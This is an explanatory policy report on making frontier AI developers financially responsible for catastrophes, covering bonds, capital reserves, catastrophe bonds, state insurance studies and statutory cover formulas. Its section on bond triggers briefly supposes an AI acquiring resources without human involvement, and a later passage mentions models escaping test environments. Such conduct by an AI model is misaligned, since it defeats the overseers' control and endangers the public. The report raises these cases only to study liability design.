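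The refund raises a similar problem, because the regulator has to decide when a firm has proved its case. Under the Clean Water Act, developers who destroy wetlands may have to create new ones, but they generally have to maintain financial assurance for only 5–10 years, which is too short to tell whether the new wetlands will work (UC Davis School of Law, 2023). Similarly, an AI model may seem safe for two years and then cause harm when a user connects it to new tools. A developer that has published the model can't recall the copies, so the danger may continue long after the refund.

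*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) draws on labour economics to look for further weaknesses in bonds. Labour economists had long asked why employers don't make workers post bonds that they would forfeit for shirking. The paper identifies moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions as obstacles.

Moral hazard can affect whoever holds the bond as well as whoever posts it. An employer who keeps forfeited bonds gains by accusing a good worker of shirking, and an agency that relies on forfeited deposits for its budget would face the same temptation. This is a reason to let a separate body decide on forfeiture, as Costanza and Cornwell suggest. Liquidity is also a problem, because workers can't post a bond larger than their assets (Lin 2004, citing Eaton and White). Similarly, an AI developer with too little money to be deterred by liability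 also has too little to deposit. Courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty much larger than the actual loss. A statute could override that rule, but would have to do so explicitly.

Shogren and colleagues illustrate these limits with farm pollution that runs off many fields into the same water. A regulator who can't tell which farm caused the damage doesn't know whose bond to take. The same problem could arise with AI if an attacker used models from several developers, or altered a published model until its origin was unclear.

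### Reserved capital

Reserved capital stays with the developer. *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd 2001), a review of American environmental law, shows that firms have many ways to put such money out of claimants' reach. They may avoid retaining earnings, shelter assets overseas, or sell their assets piecemeal and dissolve before the harm comes to light, which for pollution can take decades. Once a firm is bankrupt, environmental claims generally rank no higher than those of its other creditors.

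A rule requiring a developer to hold $20 billion would also have to forbid it from paying the money out as dividends, buying back shares with it, lending it to an affiliated company or pledging it as collateral. If the money were pledged, the secured lender would collect before the victims did.

The law should specifically bar developers from spending the reserved capital on computing. Chips are assets, but they lose value quickly, and a disaster that led governments to restrict AI would also lower their price just when victims needed the money. Shares in AI companies have the same problem, so the fund should hold cash or short-term government debt. To protect the fund if the developer goes bankrupt, the law could place it in a trust for claimants or give them priority over other creditors. The restrictions would have to last until the deadline for claims had passed, even if the developer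 had withdrawn the model or closed.

Bank capital rules, despite the similar name, require a bank to raise enough of its funding from shareholders but let it lend that money out instead of locking it away. A developer subject only to such a rule could comply while spending every dollar on data centres.

As with a minimum asset requirement, the developer has more to lose only if its shareholders put in new money. Setting aside $20 billion it already owns only ensures that the money stays available.

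Holding idle capital costs a company the difference between the return its investors require and the return the safe assets earn. At the rates in the assurance-bond example, holding $20 billion costs $1.6 billion a year. A 2% yearly chance of losing the entire sum would add $0.4 billion in expected losses, for a total of $2 billion a year. An insurer that knew the risk could cover the same loss for less, because it can use one pool of capital to support many policies that are unlikely to pay out at once.

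The $1.6 billion is probably too high. A company that holds $20 billion of Treasury bills is safer than one that doesn't, so its shareholders should accept a lower average return. This supports Costanza and Cornwell's view that tying up money isn't very expensive. But the developer may owe tax on the interest, and a young company may be unable to raise another $20 billion at any reasonable price. A company racing its rivals to buy chips may also value the money much more highly than its shareholders would if they invested it elsewhere.

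### The structure and price of a catastrophe bond

Insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) have mostly used catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. If a developer wanted one, the transaction would run as follows:

1. The developer arranges for a special-purpose vehicle, a company with no other business, to promise it a payment if a defined event occurs.
2. The vehicle sells bonds to investors and puts their money, the principal, into safe assets. These are the collateral for its promise.
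3. The developer pays the vehicle a regular premium, which the vehicle passes on to investors as a coupon. Investors usually receive the interest on the collateral too.
4. If the event occurs, the vehicle pays out some or all of the collateral. Otherwise it returns the principal when the bond matures, typically after three to five years.

The separate company holds the collateral so that the developer's creditors cannot claim it. Investors can lose their principal only if the defined event occurs, not because the developer fails to pay its other debts.

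The price starts from the expected loss, which is the share of the principal that investors expect to lose in an average year. A 2% chance of losing everything gives an expected loss of 2%, as does a 4% chance of losing half. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, add a reward for bearing the risk:

coupon = expected loss + (expected loss × risk multiple)

They report multiples of roughly 2–5 for past catastrophe bonds, with the higher figures for new or poorly understood risks. For AI they assume an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4–6, which makes the coupon 10–14% of the principal. Here is a bond at the middle of that range, assuming that the collateral earns 4%:

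| Item | Rate | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | | $400 million (paid in once) |
| Expected loss | 2% | $8 million |
| Coupon paid by the developer | 12% | $48 million |
| Interest on the collateral | 4% | $16 million |
| Investors' income in a year without a disaster | 16% | $64 million |

If the event does not occur within three years, the developer pays $144 million and receives nothing. If it occurs early in the second year, the vehicle releases $400 million, and the developer will have paid about $48 million by then.

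The trigger is the event that releases the money. An actual-loss trigger depends on the damages that the developer owes. Reti and Weil's version relies on court awards, which are accurate but slow, so victims may wait years while investors don't know whether they will get their money back. A measured-event, or parametric, trigger depends on something that an outsider can observe quickly, such as an earthquake's magnitude. It pays sooner, but it may pay when there is little damage or fail to pay when there is a great deal. An index trigger depends on losses across a whole industry. For AI, the bond would pay when total losses attributed to AI passed a stated level. Nobody would have to decide which company was to blame, but a careful developer's bond could pay out because of losses caused by a careless rival.

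### Two designs for AI developers

Reti and Weil would tie the coupon to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of each developer's safety practices. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that fell as its rating improved. The rating could draw on work by evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers would have to publish measures of their risk and accept outside audits. Regulators could also require a minimum amount of cover for a licence. Reti has a commercial interest in the idea, since he runs Exona Lab, a start-up that quantifies AI risk.

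One proposal for AI catastrophe bonds estimates the market's initial size from what developers might pay. If five companies each spent $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would cover annual coupons of 10–14% on $350–500 million of collateral. The proposal treats this as a minimum and suggests the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

Even the higher figure is only half of one percent of the losses from a $1 trillion accident, and a developer with $100 billion could pay it without help. A catastrophe bond adds to what victims can collect only if it covers losses beyond what the developer could pay itself. Price would also be an obstacle to larger bonds. Coupons of 10–14% on $20 billion of cover would cost $2–2.8 billion a year, compared with about $2 billion for holding the same sum in reserve and bearing the risk. The bond therefore makes most sense for a developer that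 can't raise the reserve.

Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose a similar instrument called an AI risk bond. It is meant for present-day failures, such as a system that exploits a loophole in its instructions or keeps giving confident false answers. The developer chooses the trigger before selling the bond, and accredited auditors rate both the trigger and the developer's risk management. If the trigger event occurs, the money goes straight from escrow to the victims.

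Their paper contains no market data or dollar estimates. It offers a model of an investor who chooses between a safe asset, which returns r per dollar, and the AI risk bond. The bond returns R if nothing happens and nothing if the trigger occurs, which has probability q. With a standing for the investor's dislike of risk, the two choices are equally attractive when

(1 − q)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

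For illustration, if the safe return is 4% and a is 1, a bond with a 2% chance of payout has to return 7.8%, and one with a 10% chance has to return 26.7%. Above a certain probability of payout, no return would attract the investor.

The bond pays out if the AI system's overall effect is bad enough, so the probability of a payout depends on investors' beliefs about that effect. The developer can offer a lower return if investors expect a better effect. Greater certainty about the effect also lowers the return, as long as investors expect the system to do better than the trigger level. Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini conclude that developers would save money both by making their systems safer and by disclosing more about them.

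### Defining the trigger

Hurricane and earthquake bonds use quantities that public agencies already measure. Even the World Bank's pandemic bonds could use an outbreak's size, growth and geographic spread, but AI has no equivalent measure. Reti and Weil suggest a trigger based on an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without human involvement. A commenter on their article asked what would happen if the money were in an account under the name of a person acting for the AI, if models from several companies worked together, or if a human used AI to obtain a biological weapon.

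Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers. A specified technical failure would move the money into escrow, and a court's finding of liability would release it. This secures the money early, but victims still have to wait for the court. It also leaves them with nothing if the harm starts with a failure that the contract didn't list.

Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini decline to list triggers, because any fixed list would soon be out of date. They expect investors to demand a higher return if a developer writes too narrow a trigger. But in their own model investors lose their principal when the trigger occurs, so investors should accept a lower return when the trigger is very unlikely to occur. Investors may dislike vague wording, but they have no reason to object to a precise trigger that excludes most of the ways victims could be hurt. A regulator or someone else acting for potential victims would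 therefore have to set the terms.

### What investors can judge

Reti and Weil describe the true probability of a covered AI loss as highly uncertain, so their 2% is an assumption, and investors have no record of past accidents to check it against. If 2% is right, investors in the $400 million bond would earn $40 million a year more than the safe rate after expected losses. They would earn $8 million more if the probability were 10%, and $12 million less if it were 15%.

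Ratings would help investors compare developers' safety practices but wouldn't tell them the probability of a disaster. Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini accept that auditors can't predict how a system will behave and can certify only that the developer manages risk well. If developers pay the auditors, they may also choose one who gives generous ratings. The paper's remedies include assigning auditors by rotation and reviewing a sample of their reports.

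An AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares, so investors could lose on the bond and the rest of their portfolios at the same time. Hurricanes rarely have that effect, which is part of the appeal of ordinary catastrophe bonds. Reti and Weil reply that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares. They also argue that if the bonds didn't sell at plausible prices, that would be a sign that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. Weak demand might equally mean that investors couldn't understand the trigger or already owned too many technology shares.

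### Whether the payout weakens care

A catastrophe bond that reimburses the developer creates the same moral hazard as insurance. So does a bond that pays victims directly, if courts subtract the payment from what the developer owes. The moral hazard is smaller if the bond covers only losses beyond the developer's assets.

With a measured-event trigger, the payout is the same however much harm follows. This rewards a developer for limiting the damage, because it can keep what the victims don't need, as in the generous policy that Kim and Koh assumed. But if the payout could exceed the damages, the developer might profit from an accident. Paying only what victims are owed would prevent this but would also remove the reward for limiting the harm.

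The surcharge in Reti and Weil's design is meant to restore the incentive for care, but at the size they expect at first, it would be too small to do so. A developer paying $10 million a year at the 10% rate has $100 million of cover. A poor rating that raised the rate to 14% would cost it another $4 million a year, while Reti and Weil say that frontier developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance. With $20 billion of cover, the same rate increase would cost $800 million a year, most of the cost of the $1 billion monitoring measure in the earlier example.

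## Experiments and statistical studies of compulsory cover and bonding

A surcharge for poor safety changes behaviour only if insurers can tell which firms are unsafe and those firms respond to the price. American states have tested this, mostly unintentionally, by changing their rules on who must hold cover and who provides it. Fuel leaks and oil-well accidents fell after two such changes, but a study of motor insurance found the opposite.

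### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Underground tanks at gas stations corrode and leak into groundwater. Cleaning up a serious leak can cost more than a small station will ever earn, so federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to carry at least $1 million of cover per leak. Owners could buy private insurance or join a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds financed mostly by fuel taxes. Such funds typically charged $100 per tank each year, whether the tank was old bare steel or new fibreglass.

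By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. All three states required owners to have cover throughout this period, so the study compares risk-based prices with flat ones rather than insured firms with uninsured firms.

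Private premiums varied widely. In 2004 Zurich, a large insurer, charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak added 10–20%. By the study's calculations, an owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, and bringing the work forward would cost about $2,700.

The table shows yearly leaks per 100 sites before and after the change.

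| Sites | Period | Michigan | Illinois | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sites, including closed ones | 1990–94 | 6.51 | 5.23 | 3.62 |
| | 1996–2003 | 2.56 | 2.82 | 1.84 |
| Sites open throughout | 1990–94 | 8.08 | 6.27 | 6.04 |
| | 1996–2003 | 3.51 | 3.72 | 3.84 |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal standards gave owners until the end of 1998 to protect old tanks against corrosion or close them. But Michigan's rate fell further than Illinois's, by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites, or 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years that comes to about 3,200 fewer leaks. At an average of $125,000 per leak, Michigan avoided roughly $400 million in clean-up costs.

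About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from owners taking more care at stations that stayed open throughout. They removed old tanks, so the number of tanks over 20 years old per station stayed level in Michigan, while it rose by 31% in Illinois.

The other half of the gain came from stations that eventually closed. Michigan did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois, since an extra $1,000–3,000 a year in premiums was too little to ruin a sound business. But the stations that closed in Michigan had leaked more often while open, and the leakiest closed sooner than in Illinois, so risk-based prices removed dangerous sites. In the comparison with Indiana, closures account for about three quarters of the gain, but Indiana's records are less reliable.

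The most obvious threat to these results is that owners may have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums, which would look like better safety. Yin and colleagues can't rule this out but consider it unlikely. Owners risked a fine of $11,000 a day and the loss of their cover if they failed to report a leak, and they had to have the ground tested whenever they removed a tank.

Some other change in Michigan is harder to rule out, since only one of the three states switched to private insurance. The study's standard errors account for mistakes in recording leaks but not for events that affected the whole state. Michigan also started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Michigan's rate also fell further in percentage terms, by 61% compared with 46% in Illinois. The split between care and closures is somewhat uncertain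 because installation dates were missing for 14% of Michigan's tanks and 53% of those in Illinois, and the researchers had to estimate when those tanks were in use. Nine other states have since closed their funds to new claims, so someone could repeat the study there.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail*, argue that fines are less effective than insurance for fuel tanks because small firms can avoid paying by declaring bankruptcy.

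### Oil and gas wells in Texas

Texas provides a test of requiring financial responsibility from oil and gas firms that previously had little or none. When a well stops producing, its operator should plug it to protect groundwater, but operators that went bankrupt often left this job to the state. Texas had required bonds from some producers since 1991, and a law passed in June 2001 extended the requirement to all producers. A firm could deposit assets with the regulator or buy a surety bond to cover the environmental costs it might leave behind.

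Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects of the bonding rule using state records on thousands of producers. The rule took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first applied for a licence, which had nothing to do with its safety or finances. So for a year, some firms had to post bonds while otherwise similar firms did not, much as in a randomised experiment.

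Many small firms left the industry. The table, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, shows the percentage of firms that left each year, counted from March to February.

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (bonds introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
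| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| All firms | 9.2 | 14.9 | 5.5 |

Boomhower estimates that the requirement raised the exit rate by 5–7 percentage points, after controlling for oil prices and other influences. Exits then fell below their earlier level, so some of the firms that left in 2002 might have left within a year or two anyway.

Output from the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5% once they had to post bonds. Boomhower found a fall of only about 1% around licence renewals in other years, too small to distinguish from chance. Many of the wells kept producing under new operators. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases (the rights to produce from a piece of land) changed hands during the year, compared with 9% in the years on either side. Among these firms' best leases, 12.8% changed hands, compared with 3.9%. Most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental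 records. Some high-cost production stopped, and its cost to society may have been greater than its value.

Environmental results improved too:

- **Abandoned wells.** Firms leaving the industry had been abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month. Afterwards they abandoned about three.
- **Water-protection violations.** The number per lease fell by nearly a quarter. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows a clear drop among small drillers and no meaningful change among large ones.
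- **Blowouts.** These uncontrolled releases from wells fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from greater care. The drillers with the worst records left, which would have reduced violations even if the remaining firms had changed nothing. The figure for abandoned wells covers only firms that left, and a firm could improve it by either plugging its wells or selling them.

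*Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower 2015), which contains an early version of the research, considers what happens if the company that issues the bond can't observe how safe a firm is. Its charges then act like a tax that drives out some firms but doesn't change how much care the others take. This result is milder than in Shavell's model, where insured firms became more dangerous when insurers couldn't observe their care. The type of contract may explain much of the difference, because a solvent firm with a surety bond still pays for its own accidents.

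The environmental estimates are weaker than those for exits and output because they mostly compare Texas before and after the law. Boomhower checked whether other changes to Texas oil and gas rules in 2001 and 2002 could explain the results, and found that these changes were mainly procedural. When he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated effect on exits was 7.5 percentage points and the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51%. Louisiana has far fewer producers, and its yearly data make the comparison rough, but the results suggest that a national shock did not cause the changes in Texas.

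The blowout figures have two further weaknesses. Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so the figures don't show whether small drillers caused the improvement. He also starts the "after" period in June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before any firm had to comply. Firms may have prepared early, but anything else that changed in those months would also affect the estimate.

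### Motor insurance and road deaths

Shavell cites a 2004 study by Cohen and Dehejia of American states between 1970 and 1998, when many made motor insurance compulsory. They concluded that being insured made drivers less careful and led to more road deaths.

Cohen and Dehejia used changes in state law to isolate the effect of insurance, rather than comparing insured drivers with uninsured ones, because people who choose to buy insurance may drive differently anyway. This method works only if the laws affected road deaths through insurance alone. If a state also changed its policing or road rules when it made insurance compulsory, those changes would distort the result.

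The difference between tanks and drivers fits the distinction in Shavell's model between care that insurers can observe and care that they can't. A tank insurer can check a tank's age, material and leak detector, which largely determine whether it will leak. A motor insurer in the period studied could ask about a driver's age and past accidents but couldn't see whether the driver was speeding or tired. Driving carefully therefore saved little on premiums, while the policy paid for the harm that carelessness did to others. The companies that bonded Texas drillers were in between, because they couldn't watch every well but could check a firm's finances and safety record.

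This explanation is plausible but not proven, since the studies differ in other ways and none of them varied only what the insurer could observe. The motor laws gave cover to people who had none, which created new moral hazard. Michigan's tank owners already had cover, from a state fund that gave them almost no reason to be careful. The Michigan study is therefore good evidence that risk-based premiums are better than flat ones, but it can't show whether compulsory insurance is better than leaving firms uninsured. The Texas study bears more directly on that question, though it concerns bonds.

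### How firms escape the bill

A firm can also respond to liability by changing its structure. Boomhower's 2015 thesis describes a 1990 article by Ringleb and Wiggins, which argued that small firms multiplied in dangerous American industries during the 1970s. Courts and regulators were then becoming more aggressive about slow-acting hazards, such as carcinogens in the workplace. A small firm has few assets to lose and can close before the claims arrive. But industries differ in many ways besides their hazards, and Boomhower warns that in such comparisons, growth in small firms can look like an effect of liability when it has another cause.

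He has the same concern about a 2002 study by Alberini and Austin, which found that toxic accidents were less likely in states with strict liability, except among the smallest firms. Limited assets could explain the exception, but small firms may also have less experience or skill.

Akey and Appel (2021) had a better test because a 1998 US Supreme Court decision gave some parent companies stronger protection from their subsidiaries' environmental clean-up costs. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5–9% compared with those of other subsidiaries. Akey and Appel attribute the rise to lower spending on pollution control, since production did not appear to increase. The main risk to this estimate is that the two groups might have diverged even without the decision. If the finding is right, it supports the earlier concern about large companies putting their AI work in thinly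 funded subsidiaries.

Firms can also sell the liability. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed American oil and gas wells as they changed owners. Low-earning wells are especially likely to be sold, and to go to low-earning firms. After a sale, they produce about as much as similar wells but are less likely to be plugged. Plugging typically costs $20,000–180,000 per well, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A seller can thus get rid of a large bill if the buyer is likely to go bankrupt before paying it.

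We would expect a lower rate of plugging if some sales were meant to avoid the cost of plugging. A more innocent explanation for the sales is that small firms may run old wells more cheaply. Similar output after a sale doesn't exclude this, because the new owner could be producing the same amount at lower cost. Owners may also sell the wells that would have been hardest to plug whoever owned them.

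The bond requirement in Texas moved good leases away from small firms, but in the national data poor wells moved towards them. This may be partly because many states' bonds are, as Boomhower notes, very small relative to the damage a well can do, so a financially weak buyer could post one and still leave most of the cost unpaid. An AI developer might similarly sell an ageing model to a company with few assets. A rule that applied only to the company that trained the model, or set the same small bond for every later owner, would not prevent this.

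### Applying the results to frontier AI

Today's leading AI developers resemble the large Texas drillers more than the small ones, at least in their ability to pay. The large drillers' exit rate and violations barely changed when the bond requirement took effect, which fits Shavell's prediction that a requirement won't affect firms already rich enough to meet it. The small drillers' response suggests that a requirement for AI could still push small companies out of the market or lead them to sell their models.

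Moving production to larger firms reduced environmental harm in Texas because those firms had better environmental records. Nobody can yet compare the records of large and small AI developers on disasters that would exceed a developer's assets. If the largest developers train the most dangerous models, concentrating the industry could increase the risk even if each of them is more careful than a start-up.

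Insurers also had far more information about fuel tanks than they have about frontier AI, because they have no comparable record for AI catastrophes. Michigan had well over a thousand leaks a year before the change. A typical leak cost much less than the $1 million of required cover, and engineers knew that old steel corrodes. An insurer could therefore charge more for an old tank and be fairly confident that replacing it would prevent leaks.

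Trout nevertheless expects insurance to have more room to reduce catastrophes than routine accidents. He argues that customers and ordinary liability already discourage many small accidents, while optimism and limited assets make firms neglect rare disasters that would mostly hurt outsiders. He also thinks a specialised insurer could closely supervise a few large developers. These are reasons to expect a benefit, but they come from economic theory and case histories, and the studies of tanks, wells and cars don't test them.

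Future researchers would find it hard to measure directly how compulsory insurance affects AI disasters. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and compulsory insurance cuts this to 0.5%. The chance of no disaster in 20 years would be 37% without the insurance and 61% with it. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the insurance had worked. Researchers would have to study more common events, such as models escaping from test environments, and judge whether the measures that prevent those events would also prevent a disaster.

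## How statutes set the required amount

Every financial responsibility requirement needs a figure, such as the $1 million of cover that Michigan's tank owners had to carry for each leak. In Shavell's models, the best figure depends on firms' assets and on what they gain from the activity. Regulators rarely know either, so lawmakers use cruder methods. Some set one sum for everyone or a scale of sums. Others base the figure on the cost of a clean-up, the largest possible spill, a separate calculation for each licence, or the amount insurers are willing to sell.

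| Regime | Method | Amount | Last changed | Accepted instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hazardous-waste sites, sudden accidents | Flat sum | $1 million per accident, $2 million per year | 1982 | Insurance, letter of credit, surety bond, trust fund, guarantee, financial test |
| US fuel tanks | Flat sum | $1 million per leak at fuel sellers and busy sites, $500,000 elsewhere | 1988 | As above, or a state fund |
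| US trucks for hire | Scale by cargo | $750,000 for general freight, $1 million or $5 million for hazardous cargo | 1985 | Insurance, surety bond, approved self-insurance |
| US buses for hire | Scale by seats | $1.5 million up to 15 seats, $5 million above | 1985 | As for trucks |
| Aircraft in the EU | Scale by take-off weight | 0.75 million to 700 million special drawing rights | 2004 | Insurance |
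| US oil tankers | Scale by tonnage | Rises with the ship's size | Adjusted periodically for inflation | Insurance, surety bond, guarantee, self-insurance |
| US hazardous-waste sites, closure | Estimated cost of the work | Current estimate for each site | Updated yearly | As for accidents |
| US coal mines | Estimated cost of the work | Cost of restoring the land, at least $10,000 | Set for each permit | Surety bond, collateral, self-bonding |
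| US offshore oil facilities | Worst-case release | $35 million to $150 million | 1998 | Insurance, surety bond, guarantee, self-insurance |
| US space launches | Maximum probable loss | Often about $100 million, never above $500 million | Set for each licence (ceiling from 1988) | Insurance, or another method the regulator accepts |
| US nuclear reactors | The most that insurers will sell | $500 million per site | 2024 | Mostly insurance |

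A firm can qualify without setting money aside by providing a guarantee, usually a parent company's promise to pay, or by passing a financial test, which requires it to show that its accounts are strong.

### Flat sums and scales

A flat sum is the easiest rule to write and enforce. *Liability requirements*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires the owner of a hazardous-waste site to be able to pay third parties at least $1 million for a sudden accident and $2 million for all such accidents in a year. Legal defence costs don't count towards these sums, so a long court case can't use up the victims' money. This US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule took effect in July 1982. The EPA's fuel-tank rule, introduced with its *Preamble to 40 CFR Parts 280 and 281* (1988), applies the $1 million figure to owners who sell fuel or handle more than 10,000 gallons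 a month, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Amount and scope of required financial responsibility*.

Requiring the same amount from every firm works reasonably well when accidents are similar. In Michigan, $1 million was enough for a typical leak, and a small station could afford the premium. When the possible harm varies widely, a single amount is too low for the most dangerous firms and too high for the safest.

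Some statutes set the required amount on a scale tied to something an inspector can check. Under the eCFR, a haulier needs $750,000 of cover for ordinary freight. For hazardous materials, the figure is $1 million or $5 million, depending on the type, according to *FMCSA Report Asserts Financial Responsibility Standards Are Inadequate* (2026), from the trade association NEFI. NEFI adds that private carriers, which use their own trucks and have no authority to work for hire, have no federal minimum. The minimum for buses depends on the number of seats, according to the eCFR's *Financial responsibility, minimum levels*. EU Regulation 785/2004 sorts aircraft into ten weight bands. An aircraft below 500 kilograms needs cover of 0.75 million special drawing rights (an international unit of account worth somewhat more than a dollar), and one of 500 tonnes or more needs 700 million.

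Seats, cargo and weight are crude measures, but each is physically connected to the harm. A bus can't injure more passengers than it carries, and a heavier aircraft does more damage when it crashes. Stepped scales give operators an incentive to stay just below each threshold. For example, a bus operator that adds a sixteenth seat must more than triple its insurance cover.

### What inflation does to a fixed figure

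A minimum set in dollars loses value to inflation unless the law adjusts it. *Bill in House Would Raise Minimum Insurance for Motor Carriers* (Lockridge, 2026) traces the $750,000 trucking minimum to 1980, when Congress deregulated the industry, while the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) dates the current level to 1985. FreightWaves' *FMCSA spotlights trucking's multi-million dollar insurance gap* describes a 2026 report to Congress in which the agency calculated that the minimum would be about $2.2 million if it had risen since 1985 with core inflation, which excludes food and energy prices, and more than $3.7 million if it had risen with medical costs.

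The minimum has therefore lost about two thirds of its value against general prices and four fifths against the cost of treating the injured. The loss is larger when measured from 1980, as in the FreightWaves opinion article *Raising the trucking insurance minimum is overdue*, which puts the inflation-adjusted minimum at about $2.8 million.

These figures don't show how much cover truckers ought to have, because the original sum may have been wrong. FreightWaves also compares the minimum with the median "nuclear" verdict, which reached $51 million in 2024. The minimum would pay less than 1.5% of that, but only exceptionally large awards are called nuclear, so the comparison reveals little about ordinary crashes. To judge whether $750,000 is enough, the FMCSA would need insurers' records of individual claims. Overdrive's *Liability insurance hike?* reports that the agency has tried both using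 its legal powers and asking for the records, without success. A regulator that had demanded claims data from the start would be better able to revise the figure.

Two members of Congress introduced a bill in April 2026 to raise the minimum to $5 million and index it (Office of Rep. Derek Tran, *Representatives Tran, García Lead Bill to Strengthen Protections for Truck Crash Victims*, 2026). *Amendment Offered by Mr. García of Illinois* (García, 2026) proposed adjusting the minimum every five years for medical inflation. Indexing would prevent another forty-year decline in the minimum's real value, but it only preserves the initial figure's value.

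### Cleanup costs, worst cases and the insurance market

Some rules base the required amount on the estimated cost of a particular job instead of setting a fixed figure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Requirements* (2013), which also contains the $1 million requirement for accidents, requires the owner of a hazardous-waste site to prepare a written estimate of the cost of closing it safely. The estimate must assume that an outside contractor does the work, and the owner must update it for inflation each year. This method suits a duty that is certain to arise and that contractors can price. It doesn't cover injuries to neighbours, so waste sites must also meet the accident requirement.

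A worst-case rule bases the required amount on the largest release a facility could cause. For offshore oil, the operator estimates the largest possible spill in barrels, and the law sets one of a few dollar amounts based on that estimate. The amount rises with the danger, but the highest is $150 million, so the rule does not guarantee full payment for a spill.

Lawmakers can also require as much insurance as the market offers, as they do for nuclear reactors. Nobody then has to estimate the potential harm, and the required amount rises as insurers offer more. But it can also fall after a disaster, when insurers withdraw and the public has most reason to want cover.

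### Maximum probable loss in space launch

The American rules for private rocket launches combine several of these methods. The United States is liable under two treaties for damage that its launches do to other countries, which is part of the reason Congress created the scheme in 1988, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and decides how much cover each one needs. It starts from the maximum probable loss, the largest loss it can reasonably expect the launch to cause.

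The definition and ceilings below come from the eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*. The modelling steps come from an outline in the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024) that the agency gave to an advisory committee.

1. The company supplies details of the launch. Once it has all the information, the FAA has 90 days to reach a figure, and it consults NASA, the Air Force and other agencies.
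2. The FAA lists the feasible accidents, such as a rocket veering off course and breaking up, and estimates the probability of each and where the debris would land.
3. It maps the people and buildings in the way. Physical models predict how many people would suffer serious injury or death, with separate calculations for those indoors and outdoors.
4. It counts $3 million for each casualty and adds the damage to property.
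5. It simulates a multitude of accidents to find the probability of each level of loss. For harm to third parties, it takes the largest loss with at least a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring. For government property and personnel, the threshold is 1 in 100,000.
6. It applies a ceiling. A company never has to show more than $500 million for third parties and $100 million for government property, or the most insurance available worldwide at a reasonable cost if that is less.

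For third parties, then,

required cover = min(maximum probable loss, $500 million, insurance available at reasonable cost)

Suppose the simulations for one launch gave the following results, which are invented for illustration.

| Loss to third parties | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|
| $3 million (1 casualty) | 1 in 100,000 |
| $30 million (10 casualties) | 1 in 1 million |
| $120 million (40 casualties) | 1 in 10 million |
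| $900 million (300 casualties) | 1 in 100 million |

The company would need $120 million of cover. The $900 million accident is possible, but the FAA would treat it as too unlikely to count.

The rules also help ensure that money is available to pay claims. An insurer can't void a policy over an unpaid premium. If the policy has a deductible, the company must put that amount in escrow or show that it has unpledged funds to cover it, which amounts to a small capital reserve. Companies may use something other than insurance if they can explain how it would pay claims, and some have deposited the full amount in an account.

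Above the required cover, the government may pay successful claims up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $3 billion after inflation as of 2013, according to Congress's audit agency (GAO 2014). Congress would have to vote the money, and under the U.S. Code none of it may go towards harm that results from the company's wilful misconduct. The launch company would be responsible for any claims beyond the government's share, as Cackley of the GAO explained to Congress, but the law doesn't require the company to insure that part. Congress has extended the arrangement to September 2028, SpaceNews reported.

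The government's layer grows with inflation but the $500 million ceiling doesn't, so the public's share of a very large accident increases over time. The $3 million value per casualty dates from 1986, and casualties determine about 80% of the third-party requirements for flight. The FAA committee noted that the federal emergency agency valued a life at $7.5 million in 2020. At that value, the 40 casualties in the example would come to $300 million instead of $120 million.

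### How solid the calculation is

The FAA chose the threshold of 1 in 10 million so that the probable loss would be more than zero. In 1996 it reasoned that strict safety rules at government launch sites already kept the chance of a third-party casualty to about 1 in a million. A threshold of 1 in a million would therefore have made the probable loss zero, and companies would have needed no insurance. The FAA didn't believe Congress had intended this.

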